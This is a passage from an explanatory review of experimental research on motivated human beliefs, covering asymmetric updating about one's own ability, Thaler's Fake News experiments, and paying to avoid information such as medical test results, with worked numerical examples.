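Suppose Lena starts at 50%, with *d* at 1, *g* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.5. A good message adds 0.88 to her log odds and takes her to 71%, when it should have taken her to 75%. A bad message then subtracts 0.55, which leaves her log odds at 0.33, or 58%. The two messages should have cancelled out and returned her to 50%. After two messages of each kind, she would be at 66%. Lena becomes too confident because, although she underreacts to both kinds of news, she underreacts more to bad news.

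The weight on the prior matters because the beliefs of people who underweight their prior drift towards 50%. With *d* at 0.9 and the other weights at 1, someone who starts at 80% gains 0.96 in log-odds from a good message and loses 1.24 from a bad one. A researcher who assumed that *d* was 1 would wrongly conclude that confident people give bad news extra weight.

High scorers also receive more good messages, as in Bolte and Fan's experiment. If high scorers respond more to all messages, *g* could exceed *b* without any motive, so researchers need to check whether the result holds among people with similar scores.

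### An experiment with 656 students

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) gave students four minutes to answer up to 30 logic questions, then sent each of them four messages about whether they had scored in the top or bottom half. Each message was 75% reliable, which the researchers explained by telling students that it came from one of two equally likely robots. "Wise Bob" always told the truth, and "Joke Bob" said "top" or "bottom" at random. Students reported their beliefs by the matching-probability method, with a prize of $3. The main analysis covers 656 students and leaves out the 38% of participants who never changed their belief or who moved it in the wrong direction at least once.

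The estimated weights were 0.92 on the prior, 0.37 on good news and 0.30 on bad news. Students therefore updated very conservatively, and they gave good news more weight than bad news by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The 224 students who received two good and two bad messages, which cancelled out, still raised their beliefs by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Both biases also appeared, with smaller weights, when the researchers included the participants they had previously excluded.

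Random errors in the reported priors could have distorted these weights. To correct for such errors, the researchers used random variation in students' confidence. They had randomly assigned students to nine versions of the test, some much harder than others. Students with a hard version were less confident, even though they competed only with others who took the same version. The correction barely changed the weights on good and bad news.

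Conservatism on its own could be an honest mistake. Someone who thinks the messages are right only 60% of the time would give all of them a weight of 0.37, which is what the students gave to good news. But that belief can't explain why they gave less weight to bad news. Weak reasoning is not an obvious explanation either, because students in the top half were as conservative as those in the bottom half and favored good news as much. Confirmation bias should have made the gap between good and bad news larger among students who were already confident, but it clearly was not larger.

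Mobius and colleagues argue that conservatism, or underreacting to good and bad news alike, can also be a way of protecting a belief. In their model, which builds on Brunnermeier and Parker's, a person enjoys thinking well of herself but must later decide whether to make an investment that pays only if her ability is high. If she only favoured good news, a lucky run of messages could make her very confident and lead her to invest when she shouldn't. Giving all news little weight as well keeps her belief at a comfortable but moderate level.

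### The same task with a robot

To find out whether pride caused these biases, Mobius and colleagues invited some of the students back a month later to judge whether a robot was in the top half. They set the robot's starting chance to the student's own earlier estimate, rounded to the nearest 5%. If the robot and the student were in the same half, the robot received the same sequence of messages as the student. The table shows the weights for students who saw the same sequence in both tasks.

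| People included | Good news about oneself | Bad news about oneself | Good news about the robot | Bad news about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who changed their beliefs, and never in the wrong direction | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus those who never changed their beliefs | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Everyone | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

In the top row, people gave news about the robot roughly twice as much weight as news about themselves. The probabilities were the same in both cases, so general difficulty with probability doesn't easily explain the difference. The researchers concluded that conservatism, the tendency to update too little in response to news, is partly motivated.

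The control says less about asymmetry. In the top row, good news received about 0.10 more weight than bad news whether people were judging themselves or the robot. The gap was smaller for the robot only as a share of the total weight, and neither gap was statistically significant. With everyone included, both gaps were significant, even though people had little reason to care about the robot. (They may have cared slightly, because the payment method sometimes gave them a bet that paid only if the robot was in the top half.)

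The conclusion about conservatism depends on which participants are included. The top row uses 160 changes of belief, eight per person, so it covers only 20 people. With everyone included, people gave news about the robot hardly more weight than news about themselves. Including participants who misunderstood the instructions may have hidden a real difference, but the control is too small to settle the question. The robot task also always came second, so practice might have made people less conservative in it, although students' conservatism had shown no clear decline over the four rounds of the first task.

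The payment method raises a further doubt because it lets people bet on themselves. The exaggeration that Benoît and colleagues found would make changes in belief look too large. It therefore can't explain the conservatism, but it could explain some of the gap between responses to good and bad news.

The version of *Managing Self-Confidence* published in 2022 again reports that both biases were substantially weaker in a neutral control. It also reports that shifting people's beliefs about their ability changed whether they entered a competition, with about the same effect on more and less biased people. People apparently do not correct for their own bias when they act on a belief.

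### Paying not to know

The model also predicts that people with little confidence will avoid finding out the truth. Mobius and colleagues asked the students how much they would pay for $2, and how much for $2 and an email saying which half they were in. The difference, which is their willingness to pay for the information, averaged 16.5 cents but was negative for 9% of students. Someone who wanted information only to make better decisions would have no reason to give up money to avoid it.

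Most students who put a negative value on learning their half also put one on learning their exact rank, so careless answers are unlikely to explain more than a few of the negative values. Less confident students were also more likely to avoid feedback. The estimates imply that raising a student's confidence from 25% to 75% lowers the chance of avoidance by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Confidence itself seems to reduce avoidance, since the relationship was similar when the researchers used only the differences in confidence that came from the random test versions and chance variation in the messages. But that estimate was less precise and significant only at the 10% level.

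### Experiments that disagree

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, repeatedly asked participants how they compared with others in intelligence and beauty. According to Mobius and colleagues, participants' beliefs after bad news were harder to predict and depended less on the strength of the evidence. Participants with low confidence were also averse to further feedback.

Later experiments produced mixed results. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reviewed eight economics experiments on beliefs about oneself. Participants gave more weight to good news in the two experiments just described, and more weight to bad news in Ertac's (2011) and Coutts's (2019). Three others found no asymmetry. In the remaining experiment, participants showed no asymmetry at first but became optimistic later, as their memory of bad feedback faded.

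Coutts compared news about participants' own performance, news about money and news that was neither good nor bad for them. He found asymmetric updating in all three cases and no difference between them. The result for neutral news suggests that people did not need a motive to update asymmetrically. If he had tested only beliefs about performance, the extra weight on bad news might have looked like a defence against disappointment. In his data, the asymmetry also depended on the sequence of messages people had received.

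Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) gave participants repeated feedback on a series of cognitive tests. Participants updated their beliefs conservatively but, on average, not asymmetrically. Those who were more conservative than others on one test tended to be so on the next, whereas differences in asymmetry were less stable. Conservatism may therefore be closer to a lasting personal trait than asymmetry is.

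In an experiment with 78 participants, Grossman and Owens found no biased updating about absolute performance, meaning people's own scores rather than their rank. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud (2023) replicated and extended that experiment and again found no evidence of bias. This result doesn't rule out bias in beliefs about rank, because a person's score may matter less to their pride than how they compare with others.

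The experiments differ in participants' starting beliefs, the structure of the messages and the size of the payments. Barron compared the experiments and concluded that none of these differences neatly explains the conflicting results. Barron's own *Belief updating* found no asymmetry when only money was at stake.

### Expecting to learn the truth

Drobner proposed that people distort their beliefs only when they don't expect to find out the truth soon. Someone who will learn her rank in ten minutes has little time to enjoy an inflated belief, and may be disappointed if she holds one. Of the 15 studies he lists from psychology and neuroscience, 14 found optimistic updating, and all of them asked about events such as future illness, whose outcomes no experimenter could reveal during the study. Among the economics experiments, only Coutts had told participants that they would learn the truth.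 But the studies differ in many other ways, and much of the psychological evidence relies on the method that Shah and colleagues criticised.

Drobner therefore varied this expectation in his own experiment. He divided 200 participants in Munich into groups of four, gave them 15 puzzles and asked how likely they thought they were to hold each rank in their group. He then told half of them that they would learn their rank at the end, and the other half that they never would. After that, each participant learned whether they had scored higher or lower than one randomly chosen member of their group, and stated their beliefs again.

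Drobner measured how closely changes in people's expected rank followed the Bayesian benchmark. Among people who would never learn their rank, for each extra place of change in the benchmark, expected rank changed by an extra 0.67 of a place after good news but only 0.08 after bad news. Among those who would learn their rank, the figures were 0.53 after good news and 0.65 after bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

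After bad news, people who would never learn their rank lowered their expected position by about a third of a place, almost regardless of how far they should have moved. Their final beliefs were, on average, not significantly more optimistic than the benchmark. The difference between the two halves of the experiment is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Drobner's reported standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference in asymmetry, and he assigned the conditions to whole sessions of 20 people, so chance differences between sessions could have affected the comparison.

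Participants may also have protected their pride by playing down the test's importance. Among those who would never learn their rank, people who happened to receive bad news said that the test mattered less for success in studies and at work than people who received good news did. Drobner found no such difference among those who expected to learn their rank. These answers were unpaid, however, so participants may have been making excuses that they didn't fully believe.

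### Excluding people who made impossible reports

Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reanalysed Drobner's data. They reproduced his results exactly, but noticed that 87 of the 200 participants had made a basic error. These participants gave a positive probability to being first after learning that they had scored lower than someone in their group, or to being last after learning that they had scored higher than someone.

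Without these participants, the asymmetry among people who would never learn their rank was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The figures were 0.74 for good news and 0.44 for bad news. Among people who expected to learn their rank, both figures were close to 1, so the conservatism had disappeared as well. Only 113 people remained. Batmanov and Grigoryeva say their analysis shows how much Drobner's findings depend on participants who may have been inattentive or confused, but does not invalidate the findings.

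Excluding these people may remove motivated errors as well as honest mistakes. Someone who refuses to rule out first place after losing a comparison could be confused, or could be holding on to a pleasant possibility. Among people who would never learn their rank, Batmanov and Grigoryeva excluded 25 of the 50 who received bad news and 16 of the 50 who received good news. Among people who expected to learn their rank, they excluded 23 of 50 after bad news and 23 of 50 after good news. We would expect this pattern if some of the errors were motivated, but the numbers are small enough that chance could have produced it. Basing exclusions on something participants did before they received any news would avoid the problem.

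Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025), in *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, tested a case between Drobner's two extremes. Their participants received messages about their rank on a similar task and learned their true rank four weeks later. They gave unfavourable messages less weight than favourable ones. If Drobner is right that people judge themselves more honestly when they expect to learn the truth soon, a four-week wait seems too long to have that effect.

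### Making the same news matter more

A neutral control differs from a task about oneself in more than the motive. A participant's prior about a robot is a number the researcher gave her, while her prior about herself is a vague impression built from years of exams. She may reasonably treat new evidence differently in the two cases, even if the researcher records the same prior of 60% for both.

Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, avoided this problem by using the same kind of IQ test throughout and influencing participants' beliefs about how relevant it was to their self-image. They report in the working paper, *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization*, that participants updated more optimistically when the test seemed more relevant. All participants judged their own rank, so the result can't be explained by their being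 more familiar with themselves than with a robot. Closer attention to a test that seems important should improve responses to bad news as well as good, so it probably doesn't explain the greater optimism either.

How easily people can misread news may also affect how much they change their beliefs. In *Protecting the Ego* (2021), Castagnetti and Schmacker told some participants plainly, on a red sign, that they were in the bottom half. Others saw a grey sign showing only an ellipsis, which in context meant the same thing. A Bayesian would respond to both signs in the same way, but participants changed their beliefs less when the unpleasant news came on the grey sign. The researchers found no such asymmetry when the news was not about the participants themselves, so a general failure to understand grey signs is unlikely to explain the result. This fits Kunda's view that people need a plausible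 reason to believe what they want.

Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, also found a strong asymmetry between good and bad news, using a new control condition designed to identify when people manipulate their own beliefs. Her results suggest that how a message makes people feel affects how they interpret it. If so, the news itself can create part of the motive, which need not fully exist before the message arrives.

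### Estimating many biases at once

Most of these experiments allow for only a few biases, so a bias they leave out could be mistaken for a motive. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tried to estimate many biases together by asking people for more than a single probability. For each of 30 urns, his 88 participants gave their best estimate of the percentage of red balls and reported how uncertain they were, once after seeing one to three balls and again after seeing three, five or seven more. Half of the urns paid one cent for every red ball in them, which gave participants a reason to hope for red.

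The model represents a belief as two numbers that work like counts of red and blue balls. Suppose a participant's belief is equivalent to 3 red and 2 blue, so she expects 60% red. She then sees 4 red balls and 1 blue. A Bayesian adds the new balls to the old counts, which gives 7 and 3, and expects 70%. If she counts each new red ball as one and a half because she hopes for red, she ends with 9 and 3 and expects 75%. If she instead counts every new ball three times, she ends with 15 and 5 and again expects 75%, but is more certain of it. A researcher who asked only for her best estimate could not tell whether she favoured red or overreacted to evidence in general.

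Gonzalez-Fernandez compared urns that paid for red balls with urns that did not, to estimate the effect of hope separately from neglect of the prior, confirmation bias and general over- or underreaction. He also allowed for the hot-hand fallacy, which here means giving the evidence too much weight when it ends in a run of one colour. This was the most common bias among individuals. Once he accounted for it, fewer people appeared to overreact in general or to be swayed by hope. Across the group, most biases cancelled out and only neglect of the prior remained.

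Runs of similar messages could also affect the standard task. Three good messages in a row might make Lena overreact for reasons unrelated to pride. But three bad ones should have the same effect on someone else, so runs would create a false asymmetry only if good and bad runs weren't equally common, or if people responded to them differently. The experiment can't show how often this happens with beliefs about oneself, because the only motive it gave participants was a payment of less than a dollar. With thirty urns per person, it is also quite uncertain which biases any individual has.

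### How far to trust asymmetric updating

There is moderately strong evidence that a motive can make people discount bad news about themselves. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary how relevant the same test seems or how plainly the same news is worded. These experiments don't depend on treating a robot as a perfect substitute for oneself. There is much weaker evidence that people usually give good news about themselves more weight than bad news. Experiments with similar tasks have found effects in opposite directions. Mobius and colleagues found that people gave good news more weight, but four messages that cancelled out raised the average belief by less than five percentage points.

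Asymmetric updating is an unreliable way to identify motivated beliefs. Coutts found it where people had nothing to gain from either answer, and in the model by Mobius and colleagues, a motivated person has a reason to underreact to good news as well as bad. A larger experiment could help by randomly varying both how much a test seems to matter and how soon people will learn their rank, with the rules for excluding confused participants fixed in advance.

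## Messages that carry no information

Experiments on asymmetric updating have to separate the effect of a motive from conservatism and other errors in how people use evidence. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) avoids this difficulty by sending people messages that a Bayesian would trust equally. Anyone who trusts the welcome messages more is therefore responding to something other than the evidence.

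### The design, step by step

Suppose Ruth, a Republican supporter, reads that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. She has to guess the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler asks for her median guess, the number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and she says 56. She earns 100 points minus her distance from the correct answer, and points raise her chance of a $10 bonus. She does best on average by giving her true median, because if she thought the answer was more likely to be above 56 than below it, a slightly higher guess would probably be closer.

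A computer then picks one of two sources at random. "True News" always sends a correct message and "Fake News" always sends a false one. Ruth reads either that the answer is greater than 56 or that it is less than 56, without learning which source sent the message. She then states the probability that it came from True News, and a scoring rule rewards her for answering honestly. "Greater" is the message Ruth would welcome, because it suggests that crime rose under a Democratic president. The correct answer was 53, so only Fake News would have sent the "greater" message.

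### Why a Bayesian learns nothing about the source

True News says "greater" when the answer is above 56, and Fake News says it when the answer is below 56. Ruth has told the researcher that she thinks these equally likely, so

P("greater" | True News) = P(answer above 56) = ½

P("greater" | Fake News) = P(answer below 56) = ½

The ratio of the two is 1, and its logarithm is zero. The same holds for "less". Whichever message arrives, Ruth should keep the probability she gave to True News beforehand. (The proof assumes that she gives no weight to being exactly right, and that the choice of source doesn't depend on the answer.)

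The method requires Ruth's guess to be her median. If she had guessed 50 while thinking it 80% likely that the answer was higher, she should have thought it 80% likely that a "greater" message came from True News, even if she had no motive to believe it.

Thaler models a motive as an extra term in the log odds:

log odds of True News after = log odds before + log [ P(message | True News) / P(message | Fake News) ] + *φ* × [ *m*(True News) − *m*(Fake News) ]

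Here *m* measures how much Ruth would like to believe that the message came from each source, and *φ* measures how susceptible she is to this wish. For a Bayesian, *φ* is zero. The middle term is zero for everyone who reports a true median, so only the motive can make her respond differently to the two messages. Suppose the motive adds 0.18 after a welcome message and subtracts 0.18 after an unwelcome one. If Ruth began at 50%, she moves to 54.5% or 45.5%, a gap of 9 percentage points. The motive has the same effect as a weak signal that is right 54.5% of the time.

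Conservatism can't produce this gap, because a conservative person multiplies the middle term by a fraction, and that term is zero here. Base-rate neglect can't produce it either, because someone who gives too little weight to the log odds before the message does so equally for both messages. Confirmation bias can't explain it, since each message agrees with exactly half of what Ruth believed. If a wish had already tilted her belief, her 56 includes that tilt, which Little showed can look just like a different prior.

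Thaler's test detects a bias towards the welcome conclusion that operates even without evidence, but it can't show whether people update asymmetrically from informative signals. Because the messages carry no information, a person who gives bad news half its proper weight and good news its full weight would still rate the two messages equally, since both weights multiply zero.

### What participants did

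Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 Americans who passed simple comprehension checks. They answered questions on nine politicized topics: crime under Obama, upward mobility, racial discrimination, gender and mathematics, refugees, climate change, gun laws, journalists' party loyalties, and whether Democrats or Republicans did better in the study. They also estimated their own performance and answered three neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

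On the politicized topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. Participants' ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between, so they seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. The gap also grew with partisanship, from an estimated 4 points for someone who liked both parties equally to about 14 for someone who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest.

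The average rating on politicized topics was 57%, although the sources were equally likely. Participants may have found messages in general somewhat credible. That would be an honest mistake, and it would raise both ratings, so it wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on these topics. Fake News always pushes people further in the direction of their error, as when it told Ruth that the answer was above 56. If people's past wishes helped cause that error, the false message will often be the one they want to hear. On neutral topics, where wishes shouldn't have caused the errors, participants didn't trust Fake News more.

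In a preregistered replication in 2019, the 1,050 people who passed the checks again trusted messages more when they suited their party. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 on new or reworded ones. The effect was not significant for three of the original topics taken individually (crime under Obama, gender, and journalists' party loyalties). The effect is evidently real in this setting, but the first experiment probably overstated its size across political questions in general.

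### Could something else produce the gap?

Participants may not have understood what a median is. If Ruth reported her average instead, and her beliefs were skewed, she might think it 60% likely that the answer was lower than her guess. She should then trust a "less" message more than a "greater" one. Thaler had also asked for a range that people thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. In about a third of cases, the guess lay exactly in the middle of this range, which suggests a belief without much skew. The gap in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages was at least as large in those cases.

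Some participants might have misreported their guesses on purpose. A participant who is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely, expects 95 points for guessing 10 and 75 for judging the source. If she guesses 20 instead, she expects only 90 for the guess but knows that "greater" is false, which earns her the full 100 for judging the source. In the first round, however, participants didn't yet know that they would have to judge a source, and their scores on both tasks were about the same as in later rounds.

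A hasty first guess is harder to rule out. Ruth might type 56 quickly, then reconsider when the message appears, remember reasons to think that crime rose, and honestly find "greater" more plausible. Thaler reports that people spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), but this is a weak test because reconsidering could take equally long after either message and still favour her party. If it does, her memory may be one-sided because of what she wants or because of what she usually reads.

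Participants may also have misunderstood the name "Fake News". If they thought this source sent true and false messages at random, the proof would still hold, because both sources would be equally likely to send any given message. The proof fails if they thought Fake News was biased against their party. Suppose Ruth believes 60% of its messages are unwelcome to Republicans, whatever the truth. She should then put the chance that a message came from True News at 56% if the message is welcome and 45% if it is unwelcome. That gap would account for the whole effect.

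Thaler checks for this misunderstanding using the second guesses that half of the participants made after judging the source. He argues that people who thought Fake News was biased would respond more to welcome messages than to unwelcome ones they trusted equally, and finds no clear sign of this. But Ruth, in the example, would respond equally to both, so the check would miss her. The question about participants' own performance is better evidence, because they trusted flattering messages more there too, and few people would suppose that Fake News was biased against them personally. Thaler notes that only men trusted flattering messages more, a difference he examines in *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020).

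Participants may also have responded expressively, answering to show support for their party rather than to report what they believed. Doing so loses them little money, since overstating the probability of True News by 10 points costs at most about one cent on average. Thaler replies that people who only wanted to show support could have done so in their first guess, and would have had no reason to move further in their party's direction afterwards. Participants' second guesses nevertheless followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones. This makes insincerity less likely, although some people may have shown support in both guesses.

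In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) raise a more general problem with experiments of this kind, which is that what people think is true can differ from what they expect a source to report. Ruth may believe that the real murder rate was 60 but expect official statistics to put it at 53. If she reports 60 and the experimenter relies on the official figure, she should expect True News to say "less". She would then trust that message more, even though it is unwelcome, so distrust of official figures would hide a motive in Thaler's experiment. It would make a motive appear where there was none only if people expected official figures to favor their party more than the truth does.

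Lilley and Wheaton surveyed 2,000 Americans. Some participants said what their political opinions would be if a certain statistic were true, while others learned that it was true and gave their actual opinions. The first group expected to change their minds, but the second group's opinions were indistinguishable from those of people who had seen no statistic. The gap between predicted and actual opinions was largest when the statistic didn't suit the person's ideology. This method doesn't need a Bayesian benchmark, but people may be bad at predicting their own reactions, or may like to appear open-minded when nothing is at stake.

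### Judging who sent a message about oneself

Avtar and Ballyk (2026) applied a similar idea to sources that differ in how informative they are. As Qiao describes it, participants received a message about something that mattered to their self-image and stated the probability that it came from the more informative of two sources. Their answers leaned in the flattering direction, especially when the source made more difference to what they should conclude about themselves. A general inability to identify sources wouldn't bias answers in that direction, and people have more reason to distort a belief about a source when their opinion of themselves depends on it.

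In such a task, a message can carry information about its source. Suppose Lena thinks it 60% likely that she finished in the top half, and the source of her message is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. She should think it 53% likely that she has the more accurate source after a "top" message, and 47% likely after a "bottom" message. This 6-point gap would arise without any motive, so a researcher has to subtract it before looking for motivated beliefs. Thaler's use of the median removes this step.

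### Good news that people don't distort

The gap in Thaler's experiment depends on both *φ* and *m*, so a single result can't show whether people are highly susceptible or have strong wishes. It also doesn't show why they want a belief to be true. They might enjoy holding it, or they might need it to defend their party or think well of themselves.

*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same design to test whether people favour a belief simply because it is pleasant. Over 1,500 participants judged messages on matters such as the survival rate of children with leukaemia, infant mortality and other people's happiness. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. The method could detect motivated reasoning, since participants rated messages that suited their party 5.3 points more likely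 to be true than messages that didn't, and flattering messages about their own performance 8.5 points more likely than unflattering ones.

People whose first guesses were too optimistic and people whose first guesses were too pessimistic both rated good and bad news about equally, so the two groups were not cancelling each other out. In a follow-up survey, similar shares of respondents expected people to distort their reasoning towards good news (36%) and towards bad news (30%). In a different group that Thaler surveyed, 69% expected good news of this kind to make people happier.

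Thaler concludes that people don't distort evidence for a belief just because it would make them happy. However, the happiness survey measured how many respondents expected good news to please people, not how much pleasure they expected it to bring. A statistic about strangers may please people only briefly. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking when people faced an electric shock or a loss of their own money, neither of which has an obvious link to pride or politics. Fear for oneself may therefore be enough to distort beliefs, even if goodwill towards others isn't.

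### Real news and cognitive ability

News outside the laboratory doesn't compare the truth with a reader's median guess. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a difficult quiz about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. They measured motivated reasoning as how much more often people were right when the correct answer suited their views than when it didn't. People with more education or higher scores on a reasoning test did better on both kinds of question, but the difference was no smaller overall. On science questions, the difference was larger among people with more education.

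The difference was also larger than in earlier studies with easier questions, and Cefala and colleagues suggest that complex topics leave more room for motives. Honest priors could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a headline is true, but what she knows about the subject suggests, correctly, that it is false. If such knowledge is right 60% of the time, she should still think the headline is 61% likely to be true, so she answers incorrectly. If it is right 90% of the time, her estimate should fall to 21%, and she answers correctly. People with no motive will therefore rely more on their existing views when questions are hard.

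In a second round, participants saw an imperfect but informative report on each answer and could revise their response. They were less willing to give up answers that suited their views, which could again reflect stronger priors. Those who overrated their quiz performance also tended to revise less, so people can resist correction simply because they misjudge how much they know.

Combining the two approaches would help, because Thaler's messages remove the influence of priors and the quiz does not. In Thaler's data, education changed the gap between welcome and unwelcome messages by less than 3 points. But years of schooling are a rough measure of reasoning ability, and he did not give participants a reasoning test.

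## Paying to avoid information

Thaler's experiments, like most of the others, gave people evidence and measured how they interpreted it. Researchers can also offer people evidence and see whether they want it. If Lena turns down a free, useful test result, or even gives up money to avoid it, as some students did in Mobius and colleagues' experiment, she may value the belief itself. She may prefer thinking she could be in the top half to risking the news that she isn't.

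### Asking for a price

Researchers can learn more about how strongly Lena feels from her willingness to pay than from a refusal, since someone who hardly cares might refuse on a whim. But if they charged Lena whatever she named, she would name less than the true amount. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure removes this temptation. Lena states the most she would pay to avoid learning her result, and a computer then draws a price at random, say between $0 and $10. If the price is no higher than the amount she stated, she pays the drawn price and doesn't learn her result. If it is higher, she pays nothing and learns it.

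Suppose not knowing is worth $4 to her. If she states $7 and the computer draws $6, she pays $6 for something worth $4. If she states $2 and the computer draws $3, she learns her result when she would rather have paid $3 to avoid it. Her answer affects whether she pays but not how much, so she does best by stating $4. If every price is equally likely, an error of *e* dollars costs her *e*²/20 dollars on average, which is 45 cents for an error of $3 and 5 cents for an error of $1. Like the scoring rules, the procedure penalizes small misreports only lightly.

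The procedure also has to allow for people who want the information. Researchers can let the price be negative, or compare the prices of two bundles, as Mobius and colleagues did with their students.

### Use, curiosity and dread

Golman and Loewenstein note that people also want information for reasons unrelated to decisions, such as curiosity and the pleasure of knowing. A price for information therefore measures a sum:

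value of information = value for decisions + curiosity + comfort or dread

Suppose Lena is considering an advanced course that would gain her $40 if she is in the top half and lose her $20 if she is not. She is 60% confident that she is in the top half, so she expects to gain $16 and enrolls. If she knew her result, she would enroll only if she was in the top half, and her expected gain would be $24. The information is therefore worth $8 for this decision. If she would still pay $4 to avoid it, curiosity and dread together must lower its value to her by $12. Curiosity can only raise that value, so dread must lower it by at least $12.

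Researchers seldom know exactly how much a piece of information helps people make decisions, but they can remove that benefit by offering information people can't act on. In *Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2016), 194 people, mostly students, could open one envelope that might hold $10 and another that might hold $100, either at once or later. Opening an envelope early couldn't help with any decision, yet 43% gave up 50 cents to open the $100 envelope early, and 18% did so for the $10 envelope. The difference suggests that people want information more when they have something better to look forward to. Others gave up 50 cents to wait, including 36% for the $10 envelope. Dread is an odd explanation for putting off news of a possible prize, so these people may have enjoyed the suspense.

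Researchers can instead keep the information useful. People then have reason to accept it both for its use and out of curiosity, so a refusal is stronger evidence of dread. However, some people who dread the news will still accept it, so the number who refuse will understate how common dread is.

### A blood test for herpes

Ganguly and Tasoff also offered participants useful information, a test for two forms of the herpes virus. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014) reported that participants saw graphic pictures of the symptoms, and that the researchers tried to eliminate every reason to decline other than a wish to avoid the result. According to Claremont Graduate University (2014), participants had already had blood drawn when they received the offer, so a fear of needles could not explain a refusal.

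About 7% of participants gave up $10 to avoid the test for herpes type 1, which causes cold sores, and 12% did so to avoid the test for type 2, which affects the genitals. Participants thought they were less likely to have type 2 (10% on average, against 34% for type 1), but 93% considered it worse. A general dislike of testing would have applied to both tests, so it doesn't explain the difference.

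The difference amounts to about ten people. The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* says avoidance was three times more likely for type 2, but in the full sample it was less than twice as likely. In another experiment, about two invented diseases, people feared one much more than the other but were about equally likely to avoid the test for each, so greater fear doesn't always lead to more avoidance.

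Some refusals also had other causes. Of the 25 people the researchers classed as avoiders, 60% later said that they would like to know whether they had the virus, which suggests that they chose carelessly or wanted to sound responsible. Nine of the ten who didn't want to know mentioned needless stress, but five worried that other people would find out and three mentioned insurers, and people can want to keep a result private for such reasons without wanting to believe anything false.

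Because the amount was fixed at $10, the experiment can't measure how much each person would have paid to avoid the test. Someone willing to pay at most $8 would have taken it, just like someone who felt no dread at all.

### Living at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable disorder that gradually destroys control of movement and the ability to think, usually from middle age. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene mutation that causes it, and a genetic test can show whether the child has inherited it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined the study. About 7% of them took it over ten years.

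The result would have been useful, since people who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, and they also made more changes to their finances. The laboratory charged only $200 to $300, though counselling could double the bill. Many people with insurance still paid for the test themselves, probably to keep the result private, so the risk of disclosure may also have discouraged testing.

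Oster and colleagues explain the avoidance by adding a test to Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism. Their model gives a healthy life with suitable plans a value of 1, and a life with the disease and suitable plans a value of 0. Let *p* be the probability of carrying the mutation, *w* the loss from planning for a healthy life and then falling ill, *a* the weight a person puts on looking forward to the future, and *C* the cost of the test. Unless *p* is very high, an untested person believes she is healthy and plans accordingly, and

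value of the test = *p* × (*w* − *a*) − *C*

If she carries the mutation, the test saves her *w* by correcting her plans but takes away *a*, the comfort of expecting good health. With *p* at 50%, *w* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, a free test is worth 0.05. If *a* is 0.7, the test is worth −0.05, and she refuses it. When *w* is larger than *a*, a higher risk makes the test more valuable, which fits the finding that people with clearer signs of the disease were more likely to take it.

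In this model, a person avoids the test because she wants to keep an optimistic belief that her evidence doesn't support. The data on beliefs partly fit this. At each visit, an examiner looked for signs of the disease but didn't tell the participant the result. As the probability implied by these signs rose towards 100%, the average probability stated by untested people rose only from 40% to just over 50%. Untested people also made plans much like those of people who knew they didn't have the mutation, so their stated optimism was probably sincere.

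Some participants might honestly have failed to notice their symptoms. Oster and colleagues adjusted for this by using the share of known carriers who noticed symptoms at each stage. But people who know they carry the mutation may watch themselves more closely, in which case the adjustment was too small.

The disease itself could also cause this failure. In *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (2013), Klinowski and Paulsen point out that the disease damages brain regions involved in self-awareness. Patients in the studies they review underestimated their own deficits but judged other people's accurately. Brain damage explains better than wishful thinking why participants with the most visible signs were the most likely to claim they had no risk at all. The optimistic model predicts that the share of people claiming this should never rise with risk.

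People without symptoms put their risk at about 40%, not far below the true 50%, and hardly any of them took the test. Avoidance was therefore common even among people with little sign of distorted beliefs. Extreme optimism appeared mainly among people with symptoms, whose illness could have caused it.

### Not wanting to know who gets hurt

People may also avoid information that would make them feel selfish. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced a game in which one player chooses between two options that pay both herself and a stranger. She knows that option A pays her $6 and option B pays her $5. A computer has picked one of two equally likely sets of payments for the stranger, and she can click a button to see which one for free.

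| | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the stranger | $6 for her, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the stranger | $5 for her, $1 for the stranger |

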